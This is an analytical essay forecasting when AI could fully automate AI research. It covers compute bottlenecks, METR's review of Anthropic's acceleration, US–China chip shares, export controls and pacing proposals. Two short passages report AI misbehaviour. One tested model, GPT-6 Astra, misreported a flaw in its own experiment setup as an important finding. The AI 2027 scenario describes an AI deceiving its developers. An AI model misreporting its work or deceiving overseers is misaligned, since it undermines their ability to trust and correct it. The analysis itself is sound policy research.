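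This is a good argument about which country leads, but it matters less for when anyone reaches a milestone, since a leak helps a laggard catch up but doesn't necessarily advance the frontier. The leaks are also incomplete. When Anthropic redacted parts of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", so it evidently believed that its rivals did not yet have it.

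The AI Futures Project based its claim that America was ahead partly on evidence about the Chinese company DeepSeek. Early reports said DeepSeek had trained an impressive model for $6 million, but the group preferred a later estimate that put the real cost closer to $1.6 billion. It also pointed to comparisons in which Western models from around the same time gave better performance for their price. The group was less sure about talent, because it could not say whether America's ability to recruit researchers from all over the world outweighed China's larger population.

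The group then assumed, for the sake of argument, that China had two to four times as much talent. In one scenario from its model of AI taking over research, AI makes the research workforce 1,000 times larger, and every AI worker is as good as the best human researchers. Progress is still only 25 times as fast, because the researchers run short of compute to test their ideas. The group wrote that a two- to fourfold advantage "barely even registers" on that scale.

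The 25-fold speedup doesn't support that last step. A thousandfold increase in labour is about ten doublings. If each has the same proportional effect, each makes progress 38% faster, and a fourfold advantage in talent, or two doublings, makes it 1.9 times as fast. The AI workers in the model are also better than the average human researcher, so the real increase in labour is more than a thousandfold. Counting their quality as another factor of ten lowers the effect of a fourfold advantage to about 1.6 times, which would still be a large difference between two countries. The group may well have been right that America's lead in chips would outweigh the talent advantage.

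### Substitutes and complements

If compute stays fixed, the value of extra researchers depends on whether their labour can replace experiments. Suppose 100 researchers share enough compute for 100 experiments a week. If every idea needs its own experiment, hiring another 900 researchers adds nothing, and economists would call labour and compute complements. If the new researchers can design better experiments, or learn as much from smaller ones, they can partly make up for the missing compute, and labour and compute are closer to substitutes.

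The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures this. A standard formula for research effort R, with labour L and compute K equally important at the start, is:

R = (½ × K^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

The inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. At exactly 1, the formula becomes R = √(K × L). The table shows the factor by which research effort increases when labour grows and compute stays fixed.

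| σ | Labour × 4 | Labour × 10 | Labour × 1,000 | Limit with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 2.3 | 4.6 | 330 | None |
| 1 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 32 | None |
| 0.8 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 8.3 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The AI Futures Project's 25-fold speedup is just below the figure for σ = 1. The rows for σ = 1 and σ = 0.8 are almost the same when labour grows fourfold, but differ by a factor of four when it grows a thousandfold. The effects of today's modest increases in labour are therefore poor evidence of what a fully automated lab could do.

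In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ, the percentage by which compute per employee rises when pay rises 1% relative to the price of compute. They looked at the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If the companies responded by buying far more compute per employee, they were presumably able to use it in place of people.

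The basic version gave σ = 2.58, which makes the two inputs strong substitutes. The other version counted experiments nearly as large as the largest training runs, instead of raw compute, and gave σ = −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

The versions disagree because they put opposite price changes into the same calculation. Suppose each operation becomes ten times cheaper while the largest training runs use a hundred times as many operations. A full-scale experiment then costs ten times as much. Labs in the sample spent a growing share of their money on compute. In the basic version, compute had become cheaper, so the growing share suggests that it can replace researchers. The other version uses the rising cost of full-scale experiments, so the same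 trend suggests that labs can't easily do without compute.

Neither estimate is strong evidence. There are only 27 observations, one for each company and year, and the headcounts include staff who do no research. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute either, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of full-scale experiments each company could run, which is one of the two inputs in the second version, and they warn that the result could be badly wrong. When they recalculated compute prices, the basic estimate fell to 0.89, which would make the inputs complements rather than substitutes. With data from 2020 onwards it was 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67. They nevertheless describe their findings as qualitatively similar in every check.

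Their theoretical result is more useful. They assume that AI can fully replace human researchers and ask when algorithms would improve explosively on a fixed stock of chips:

- if σ is above 1: φ + λ > 1
- if σ is exactly 1: φ + (1 − γ) × λ > 1
- if σ is below 1: φ > 1

Here φ measures how past progress affects the difficulty of further progress, λ measures how well research effort adds up when many people work in parallel, and γ measures the importance of compute. The last condition requires ideas to become easier to find as algorithms improve, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. If it held, human researchers could cause an explosion without any AI help.

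A low σ would therefore be strong evidence against a software-only singularity. It would be weaker evidence against a forecast of the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), which doesn't depend on how fast research goes afterwards. Forecasters also disagree about how much research would speed up at that point. In METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a small pilot study, experts thought a threefold acceleration would be more likely than not if a panel agreed that AI could replace human researchers. Some superforecasters were much more sceptical.

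The AI Futures Project also cited OpenAI's budget, which had six times as much for compute as for labour, as implicit support for its figure of 25. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the budget presumably includes large training runs as well as experiments. When σ is 1, a company that spends efficiently divides its money in proportion to each input's importance. If all the compute spending is counted, labour has a weight of one seventh, and a thousandfold increase in labour would speed research up only 2.7 times. If experiments are a quarter of the compute spending, as the one-to-three ratio implies, labour's weight rises to 40% and the speedup to 16. Without a separate figure for experiments, the budget is consistent with either a moderate or a severe shortage of compute.

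### Where researchers train and work

The best-known count of AI researchers by country is the *Global AI Talent Tracker* from MacroPolo, a think tank at the Paulson Institute in Chicago. It covers researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and treats them as roughly the top fifth of the field. Of the 2022 group, 47% earned their first degree in China and 18% in the United States, but 42% worked in the United States and 28% in China. Three years earlier, 59% worked in the United States and 11% in China. The share working in China had therefore risen well before the recent restrictions. The figures are four years old, and conference authors are an imperfect guide to the staff of companies that keep their best methods secret.

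Both governments have since made it harder for researchers to move. In September 2025 President Trump ordered employers to pay $100,000 for a new H-1B visa petition, the usual route for skilled foreign staff. Immigration officials later said the fee did not apply to people already in the country who were changing their status, such as students finishing a degree. This exempts many of the researchers American labs would most like to hire. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States.

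Companies have competed fiercely for the same researchers. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Such offers suggest companies think a few researchers are worth far more than the average, a difference that a headcount doesn't measure. Researchers who change labs also bring methods with them.

Nobody appears to have shown that any of these changes altered the pace of the frontier. The evidence covers where people work and what employers will pay for them, and there is no matching measure of how fast research would have gone otherwise. Rough arithmetic suggests why an effect would be hard to see. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt:

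software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

If the leading company lost a tenth of its research labour, its software progress would slow by about 6%. If software accounts for half of the growth in effective compute, overall progress would slow by about 3%, and a milestone two years away would arrive about three weeks later. Losing the people with the best research taste would slow progress more, but visa rules would have to do great damage to move a 2027 forecast by several months. They could matter much more for a forecast about the late 2030s, because a student they discourage now might have become a senior researcher by then.

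### Anthropic's acceleration

AI's own contribution to research now looks much larger than any of these effects. A small METR team spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining research at Anthropic, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). The team reviewed staffing, training compute, employee surveys and the performance of released and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. From this work, METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed. According to Lifland and colleagues, METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, and it guessed that AI was responsible for "perhaps ≈80%" of the current acceleration.

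Eighty per cent of a doubling, on a logarithmic scale, is 2^0.8, or about 1.7. This matches the AI-driven speedup that Lifland and colleagues took from the report before moving their forecast earlier. Applying the same share to the ends of METR's range gives 1.2 to 2.4. METR thought other factors had probably played a larger part in late 2025, so the 80% does not apply to the whole year.

Outsiders can check only part of this. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. The remaining evidence is mostly an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its results depend on the analysis, hence the earlier range of 1.1 to 2.9, and according to Lorica the estimate falls to 1.4 when models from other labs are included. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers.

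According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the report's historical rate covers a short period, from March 2024 to October 2025. He adds that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump, at Anthropic's Mythos, with a steady rate before and after. The unreleased models make that reading hard to defend, but only Anthropic and those it gives access can measure them. The doubling did not surprise Mowshowitz, but Greenblatt had expected a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

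Anthropic's statements broadly agree with METR's. The company told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, which requires the pace of progress to have doubled, plausibly because of AI. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thinks Anthropic has already met that threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation and did not see the redacted material. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, though it agreed that they posed a low risk of catastrophe.

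### Faster workers and faster progress

Doubling the pace of overall progress implies a much larger uplift to researchers, because their labour is only one input. In Cotra's calculation, if physical compute and better algorithms normally contribute equally to effective compute, and physical compute keeps its old pace, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. If labour and experiments matter equally to algorithms, labour then has to increase ninefold, the square of that speedup.

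Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra gets a range of four to nine. Faster research also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so maintaining the new pace takes ever more labour. Cotra therefore guesses that the present uplift is about 10, and staff at Anthropic informally report about 12.

The agreement is less reassuring because the doubling is uncertain. Under the same equal-weights assumptions, progress at 1.3 times the old rate would require an uplift of about 2.6, and progress at three times the old rate would require an uplift of 25, so almost any figure that staff reported would fit within METR's range.

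Self-reported gains in speed may overstate gains in value. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median answers were that AI tools made people three times as fast but raised the value of their work only 1.4 to 2 times. METR expects this kind of gap because people may use the time they save on less important jobs. Counting finished code can mislead in a similar way. Kwa considered what a rise in Anthropic's code output implies if the rest of the job becomes the bottleneck. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and every project needs the same mix of coding and other work, even instant code would only double the number of projects. Any rise in code output beyond that must come from a change in how researchers work, or from code that adds little.

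Experiments can avoid some of these problems. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people spent eight hours speeding up a program that trains models. METR randomly assigned each person either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 were 1.8 times as fast, taking about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. The study compared two models, so the uplift over working without AI should be larger. But it was a pilot with a single task and an easily measured result, so it can't confirm a tenfold uplift to research as a whole.

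Tadepalli accepts that Anthropic has accelerated but disputes how much of this is due to AI. If AI makes researchers more productive, the company has a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments. METR is confident that training compute does not explain the acceleration, but experiments are a separate use of chips and could still explain part of it. With the exponents above, tripling software progress through labour alone requires a 7.4-fold uplift. If compute for experiments grows in step with labour, a threefold uplift is enough. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. The argument is sound but incomplete, and Anthropic's records of how it used its chips could settle the question.

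It also affects what the doubling shows about substitution. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that a twofold speedup from extra labour rules out the strongest views of the compute bottleneck. The table of elasticities supports this if compute for experiments kept its old pace. At σ = 0.5, no amount of labour can make research more than twice as fast, and algorithmic progress would have had to speed up two- or threefold. But a tenfold increase in labour makes research 3.2 times as fast at σ = 1 and 2.7 times as fast at σ = 0.8, a difference too small to detect with present data. Davidson therefore changed his view of this bottleneck only slightly, while moving strongly towards an earlier date for full automation. If Tadepalli is right that experiments grew as well, the doubling rules out even less.

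### Can AI do the whole job?

SAR requires AI that can do without human researchers, and even a large uplift doesn't show that it can. Epoch AI has tested models on whole tasks from its own research business and graded their work as it would an employee's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the October round, in which the best two models met 65% of the requirements on average. They did better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended work. For example, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment in which it gave the models it was testing too little room to answer. As a result, 22% of the runs returned nothing, which GPT-6 Astra reported as an important finding about the models' abilities.

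The November round tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the employee standard on any task. On research tasks the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings.

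These are failures of research taste, which SAR requires. Epoch AI's results therefore count against the view that SAR has nearly arrived, though they are compatible with Anthropic's acceleration, since a person can correct a flawed draft faster than they can write one from scratch. The results are weaker evidence about 2027. Hong and colleagues warn that a score of 65% doesn't mean AI is 65% of the way to doing the job, because the remaining requirements may be the hardest. But they have already dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually does it acceptably on the first attempt. Epoch AI's work also differs from training frontier models, and Anthropic has better models than the public ones.

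Until AI can do every part of the research, the number of human researchers continues to matter. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives a limit on research capacity when AI labour is unlimited but some tasks still need people:

maximum capacity = L ÷ (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

L is human labour, α is the share of tasks that AI can do, and σ is now the elasticity of substitution between research tasks, which has to be below 1. If no task can stand in for another, σ is 0 and the limit is the same as in Kwa's simulation, a hundredfold increase when AI does 99% of tasks. If σ is 0.5, the limit at the same 99% is a ten-thousandfold increase. The limit is always proportional to L, so it would halve for a company that lost half of its human researchers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists compute for experiments, for running AI workers and for training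 as further possible bottlenecks, and these would remain even after AI took over every human task.

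## Coordination: how much compute one project can gather

A company can run experiments only on chips it owns or rents. If the world had 100 million H100e, one project might hold half of them, or a thousand projects might hold 100,000 each. The single large project would have 500 times as much compute as any of the thousand. To get from world supply to the compute of one developer, a forecaster needs two more numbers:

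a project's compute = world stock × its country's share × the fraction of that share gathered in one project

### The shares in *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project estimated that in 2024 the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips, China 15% and everyone else 10%, and expected those shares to stay about the same through 2027. Its scenario, *AI 2027*, nevertheless puts China only three to six months behind, because China concentrates its chips while America's remain scattered. In 2026 China starts sending all its new chips to one site, the Centralized Development Zone (CDZ), which comes to hold 10% of the world's AI compute, compared with 15–20% for the leading American company.

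With the 100 million H100e that Dean forecast for the end of 2027, the identity gives:

| Project | Country's share | Fraction gathered | Project's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading American company | 75% | 20–27% | 15–20 million H100e |
| China's CDZ | 15% | 67% | 10 million H100e |

Concentration therefore cuts America's advantage from a factor of 5 to between 1.5 and 2. Dean expected the leading company's compute to grow 3.4-fold a year, with a factor of 2.25 from growth in the world stock and 1.5 from the company's rising share of it. At that pace, the American leader would have passed 10 million H100e four to seven months before the end of 2027, close to the lag in the scenario.

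### When and who

If China's chips stay scattered, so that its largest project has 3% of the world's compute, the American leader would have had that much 16 to 19 months earlier. If the largest Chinese project has only 1%, roughly DeepSeek's share when the AI Futures Project was writing, the gap is 27 to 29 months. These gaps reflect chips alone. If both countries use the same methods, and the methods improve threefold a year, effective compute grows about tenfold a year and each gap roughly halves.

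Rejecting the assumption of Chinese centralisation hardly changes the date of the milestone, because the date depends on whichever project gets there first, and the American leader still has 15–20 million H100e. The assumption mainly affects who will be close to the frontier.

The gap between the leading project and its nearest rival could still affect the date by influencing people's decisions. In *AI 2027*, the leading American company finds evidence that its AI is deceiving it and has to choose between racing on and slowing down. China is close behind, which is a reason to race. A company two years ahead might choose differently. But a forecast that assumes no deliberate slowdown already excludes most of this effect.

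Rejecting American concentration, however, would delay the milestone. Dean expected the leading company's share of world compute to rise from 5% at the end of 2024 to 20% at the end of 2027. If it stayed at 5%, the company would finish 2027 with 5 million H100e instead of 20 million, and would not reach 20 million until about September 2029. The milestone would slip by less than that delay, about nine months if methods kept improving threefold a year, and more if the chip shortage also slowed research.

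Which country leads can also depend on when the milestone arrives. The AI Futures Project thought China might make significant numbers of its own chips by the early 2030s, and agreed that China would be in a strong position if the intelligence explosion came that late. A forecaster who moves the date from 2027 to 2033 should therefore reconsider the national shares.

### How concentrated American compute is

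Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million of the roughly 16 million H100e running at the end of 2025. In September, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gave estimates for five developers. The last column shows each median divided by 16 million.

| Developer, December 2025 | Median, H100e | 90% range | Share of world |
|---|---|---|---|
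| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

Dean forecast that the leading company would have 9% of 18 million H100e, or 1.6 million, at about that time. That is very close to the estimate for OpenAI, whose compute had quadrupled in each of the previous two years.

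Ownership figures make the industry look far more concentrated. According to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter, but it rents many of its chips to other companies, including Anthropic, and needs others for search and advertising. Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind gets a little under half of Google's working chips, though anything from a third to two thirds is plausible. A forecast of AI research should count only the compute available to a lab.

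If OpenAI's compute quadruples again in 2026, the company will have about 7 million H100e at the end of the year. That would be about 18% of the 39 million that should be running if chip sales stay on trend. This share would already be within the range that *AI 2027* gives for the leader in 2027.

A rising share can't speed up growth forever. Epoch AI gives the example of two leading companies that start with 20% of the world's compute between them and grow fourfold a year while the world stock triples. They double their share in two and a half years and hold about 80% within five. After that, they can grow only about as fast as the world stock. For them to keep growing fourfold, world spending on AI chips and data centres would have to more than double every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Dean's 1.5-fold annual increase in share is therefore reasonable for a forecast about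 2027, but a forecast about the mid-2030s should assume little or no increase by then.

### Whether China has centralised its chips

China appears to have a smaller share of the world's AI compute than it had in the scenario. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025, and that this share had been falling. The estimate excludes smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, both of which Dean tried to count. Epoch AI doubts that smuggling could supply the millions of chips needed to close much of the gap with the largest American companies, but it has no estimate for foreign rentals.

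An official Chinese figure gives a similar range. Cheng (2026), in *National computing grid to become 'public utility'*, reports that China had 1,882 exaFLOPS (billion billion operations a second) of "intelligent computing capacity" in March 2026. That equals about 1 million H100e if the figure counts 8-bit operations, or 1.9 million if it counts 16-bit ones. Chip companies had sold about 25 million H100e worldwide by then, so China's share was between about 4% and 8%.

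A project would need about 4 million H100e to hold 10% of the world's running compute at the end of 2026. That is roughly four times what Epoch AI counted for all Chinese companies a year earlier, so even complete centralisation would probably not have produced the CDZ on schedule.

China does plan to connect its computing centres, but much more slowly and for a different purpose. The stated aim is to make computing available to users everywhere, like electricity. Gao Wen, who directs the state-backed Peng Cheng Laboratory, described three stages in July. The first, about 70% complete, is to list the country's computing resources in one database, but this doesn't let anyone assign all the listed chips to one training run. Over the next five years, the network should begin to coordinate tasks within companies or between cooperating firms. Moving work freely among providers could take one or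 two decades.

The government may move faster than that. *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report of a draft plan to link the country's scattered data centers into one grid by 2028, with state telecom companies running most of it. China would spend the $295 billion over five years, an average of $59 billion a year. The largest American cloud companies are on course for $770 billion in capital spending in 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI.

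Chinese companies are still building separately. The energy company Envision opened a data-centre campus in the northern city of Ulanqab in August, with a planned capacity of 2 gigawatts, and DeepSeek reportedly plans its own large site there, according to Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek’s Ulanqab pivot taps China’s energy strengths, natl plan* (2026). *Two Loops* (2026), from the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress, counts several organisations near the frontier in each country. The best evidence of movement towards a national project is that DeepSeek is now partly state-owned, as Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) describes, and that its valuation rests partly on expected state support. That could make it easier to direct chips to DeepSeek later. A secret project is also possible, but it would have to draw on the same small stock of chips.

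A forecaster can therefore reject the assumption of Chinese centralisation on present evidence. Yet the lag it was supposed to explain looks about right. Epoch AI found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and which include DeepSeek's, have trailed the best closed models by about four months on its capabilities index since January 2026. Compute alone would suggest a much longer gap. Leaks and published methods probably explain some of the difference, and the comparison may understate the gap, since American companies also have unreleased models. Either way, a forecaster shouldn't convert a ratio of chips directly into months of lead.

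### How a project gets more chips

OpenAI and Anthropic own very few of the chips they use, so they gather compute mainly by raising money and signing contracts. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and it reportedly planned to double its quarterly spending on compute to about $6 billion in the second. In May it agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month. Colossus 1 has about 280,000 H100e, equal to nearly a quarter of the compute Anthropic had at the end of 2025. Contracts like this can move chips from one lab to a stronger rival within months, without new factories. But cloud customers have already reserved much of the world's compute for years ahead, typically on five-year contracts.

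Companies can also merge. SpaceX bought xAI and then the coding company Cursor, whose staff now develop models jointly with xAI's. A government could go further and combine its country's leading AI projects, as the United States does in one of *AI 2027*'s two endings. Combining the five labs in the table would have created a project with 6.1 million H100e, 3.5 times as much as OpenAI had. At Dean's growth rate, compute increases by that factor in about a year, and a government could make this gain only once. The real gain would be smaller, because the chips are of several designs, sit in data centres far apart and are often in use serving customers.

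### Training, experiments and customers

A project's total compute also has to serve several purposes. Dean's forecast for the leading company changes this split almost as dramatically as the total:

| Use | 2024 | End of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 20% |
| Generating training data | 20% | 22% |
| Research experiments | 4% | 35% |
| Running AI researchers | 1% | 6% |
| Serving customers | 33% | 13% |
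| Monitoring | 2% | 4% |

The company's total compute grows 60-fold in this forecast, from 250,000 to 15 million H100e, but its compute for experiments grows 525-fold, from 10,000 to more than 5 million. A forecast in which AI researchers need many experiments depends heavily on that change.

The record so far doesn't support it. Dean expected customers to take 30% of the leading company's compute in 2025, but they took about half of OpenAI's. Epoch AI estimates that more than half of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to research and training, and most of that to experiments. Experiments therefore already had more than a quarter of the total, and reaching 35% would multiply their share by less than 1.4. With the same growth in total compute, experimental compute would grow at most 84-fold. The two forecasters may distinguish experiments from training runs differently, but that alone is unlikely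 to explain a gap this large.

Companies also find it hard to stop serving customers, because customers' payments help finance the next data centre. A company that did so could roughly double its research compute at once, but would then have to persuade investors to pay for everything. Such a move is most plausible shortly before a milestone, when a few months of extra experiments might seem worth more than the lost revenue.

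### One large project or several rivals

Spreading compute across companies slows the leading one because each company pays for its own training runs and repeats experiments its rivals have already done in secret. According to the formula Tadepalli uses, OpenAI's software progress would be about 1.8 times as fast if it had 3.5 times as much research compute.

Competition, on the other hand, brings more chips into AI research. In 2023, Google's leaders saw ChatGPT as a threat to the survival of the company's search business, and the success of OpenAI and Anthropic gives Google a strong financial reason to keep DeepMind well supplied with chips. Meta said in early 2025 that most of its capital spending that year would go to its core business, but after falling behind in AI, it hired aggressively and promised its AI lab "industry-leading levels of compute". A single national project would face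 less of this pressure, and would probably try fewer research ideas.

Nobody has observed the same industry with and without a merger, so the size of either effect is uncertain. Pooling would give the leader more chips almost immediately, while competition mostly affects how many chips companies order for later years. A merger in early 2027 would therefore probably hasten a milestone expected in 2027 or 2028, if the reorganisation didn't take too long, but it could hasten or delay one expected in the 2030s.

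Having several close rivals also makes the forecast less sensitive to trouble at any one company. *AI 2027* put the other American companies three to nine months behind the leader. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated the real lead at roughly zero to two months, though Anthropic's later acceleration may have widened it. If the gap is still about two months, the leader's bankruptcy would delay the milestone by only about two months.

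## Policy response: export controls, regulation and a deliberate slowdown

A law or treaty that slowed every leading AI company at once could delay a milestone by years, unlike the failure of a single company. Forecasters can either make their forecast conditional on no slowdown, as Lifland and colleagues do, or estimate the probability of a slowdown and include it in the overall forecast.

### Giving a slowdown a probability

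Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2030 if nobody deliberately slows AI development, and a 15% chance if somebody does. If the chance of no slowdown is 70%, the total is:

0.70 × 0.60 + 0.30 × 0.15 = 46.5%

Now suppose the forecaster lowers the chance of no slowdown to 40% because of political news. The total falls to 0.40 × 0.60 + 0.60 × 0.15, or 33%, although the assumptions about chips, algorithms and researchers haven't changed. Someone who saw only the two totals might conclude that AI progress had been disappointing.

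The 15% depends on an assumption about how long a slowdown would last. A one-year delay would reduce the chance of the milestone by the end of 2030 to what it would otherwise have been by the end of 2029, perhaps 50%. A ten-year agreement might reduce it to 5%. An average of 15% assumes that almost four fifths of possible slowdowns would be long. If they would all be short, the right figure is 50%, and doubling the chance of a slowdown from 30% to 60% would lower the overall chance of the milestone by only three points.

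The chance of a slowdown also depends on how fast AI is advancing. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) expects governments to try to control the speed of AI development in the near future, perhaps because they hear that AI is improving itself or because harmful incidents keep happening. Both triggers are more likely if progress is fast, which makes the 60% harder to choose than it looks.

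Suppose AI research is equally likely to turn out easy or hard. Without intervention, the milestone is certain to arrive by 2030 if research is easy and has a 20% chance if it's hard, so the technical forecast is 60%. Suppose also that the chance of a slowdown is 50% if research is easy and 10% if it's hard, which still averages 30%. The milestone then arrives in only 49% of the futures without a slowdown, because research is hard in most of them. Using 49% in the formula instead of 60% lowers the total from 46.5% to 38.5%. A forecast of how fast AI could advance if nothing held it back is therefore too high to use in the formula, unless the forecaster thinks governments would be just as likely to act if progress were slow.

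### Why readers miss the condition

The November update by Lifland and colleagues puts its main claim in bold, followed by the no-slowdown condition in brackets. Anyone who shortens the sentence will probably cut the brackets first. The condition is also easy to miss because it describes the present. Unlike "if war breaks out", "if nobody slows AI down" doesn't seem to require readers to imagine any change. Readers who then treat the forecast as unconditional are assuming, usually without noticing, that the probability of a slowdown is zero.

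The forecasters did not assume the condition would hold. In the same post, they called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

### Export controls

Export controls mainly affect who has the chips. An essay by Anthropic on American leadership in AI describes two scenarios, both set in 2028, when the company expects transformative AI to have arrived. In one, the United States has tightened its controls and kept its advantage in compute. In the other, it hasn't, and Chinese companies have caught up.

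The newest American control took effect on 19 November 2026. Chinese companies had been renting advanced American chips in other countries, which let them use the chips without importing them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, wanted to bring such remote access into line with its limits on shipping chips (BIS, 2026).

The law firm Morrison Foerster explains the rule in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Exporters need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies based in China or in other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold for "significant" compute is a total processing performance of 12 million, or about 760 H100s, and linked data centres count as one. Data centres that already provide this much have 90 days,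 until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned customers.

American policy had moved in the opposite direction earlier in the year. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, in January the Commerce Department stopped presuming that it would refuse licences to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China, and began reviewing applications case by case. A forecast that assumed steadily tighter controls would have been wrong for most of 2026.

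The first reports of the November rule's effects come from unnamed sources and describe what companies expected in the rule's first week. Moonshot, the Chinese maker of the Kimi models, expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas compute and gets no licensed access, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Its rival Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November but may now have to wait until 2027. That delay began before the rule, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic had become better at preventing distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one.

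Even if Moonshot's schedule slips by a year, the date of the first Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) needn't change, because an American company is likely to build one first. The rule could also bring the date forward. The Business Times reports that data centres in Asia are approaching American clients to replace Chinese demand. Suppose Chinese companies had been renting 2% of the world's compute and all of it went to an American company that already had 20%. That company's compute would rise by a tenth, which at the growth rate in Dean's forecast would save it about four weeks. In practice several companies would share the chips, so the leader would gain less.

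Export controls could affect the date more through politics, by making it easier for the United States to slow down. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the country has room to slow down because it has about nine times as much AI compute as China. That argument is weaker if export controls fail, or if China pools its compute and the United States can't.

### Reporting and audit laws

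American state laws on frontier AI mostly require companies to disclose information. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue 72 hours to report such incidents, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, as Morrison Foerster explained in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

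These requirements don't limit how much compute a company may use or how capable its models may become. The fines are also small for companies of this size. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation, about what Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX for 35 minutes of computing. A forecaster can therefore reasonably leave the date that assumes no slowdown unchanged.

Disclosure could still make a later slowdown more likely by helping governments enforce limits on AI research. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes that companies regularly report how they divide their compute between AI research, safety research and customers, and that outside auditors check the reports. He argues that almost any limit on AI research needs these disclosures, because a company could otherwise do the forbidden research on unmonitored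 chips.

### Pacing in one country

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to the think tank IFP. Pacing means deliberately delaying the time at which AI reaches a given level of capability. The following month, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* set out four ways for the United States to start by itself:

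| Option | Proposed rule | A weakness the group identifies |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Companies use all their compute to serve customers | They could stockpile training data for later |
| Compute minimums | At least 70% of compute goes to customers and 25% to published safety research | Most of the extra time comes while AI is less capable, when it is worth less |
| Older models only | AI research may use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier | Auditors must decide what counts as AI research |
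| Risk ceiling | Outside assessors estimate each company's existential risk, which must stay below a limit such as 1% a month | The estimates are subjective, and companies will press for low ones |

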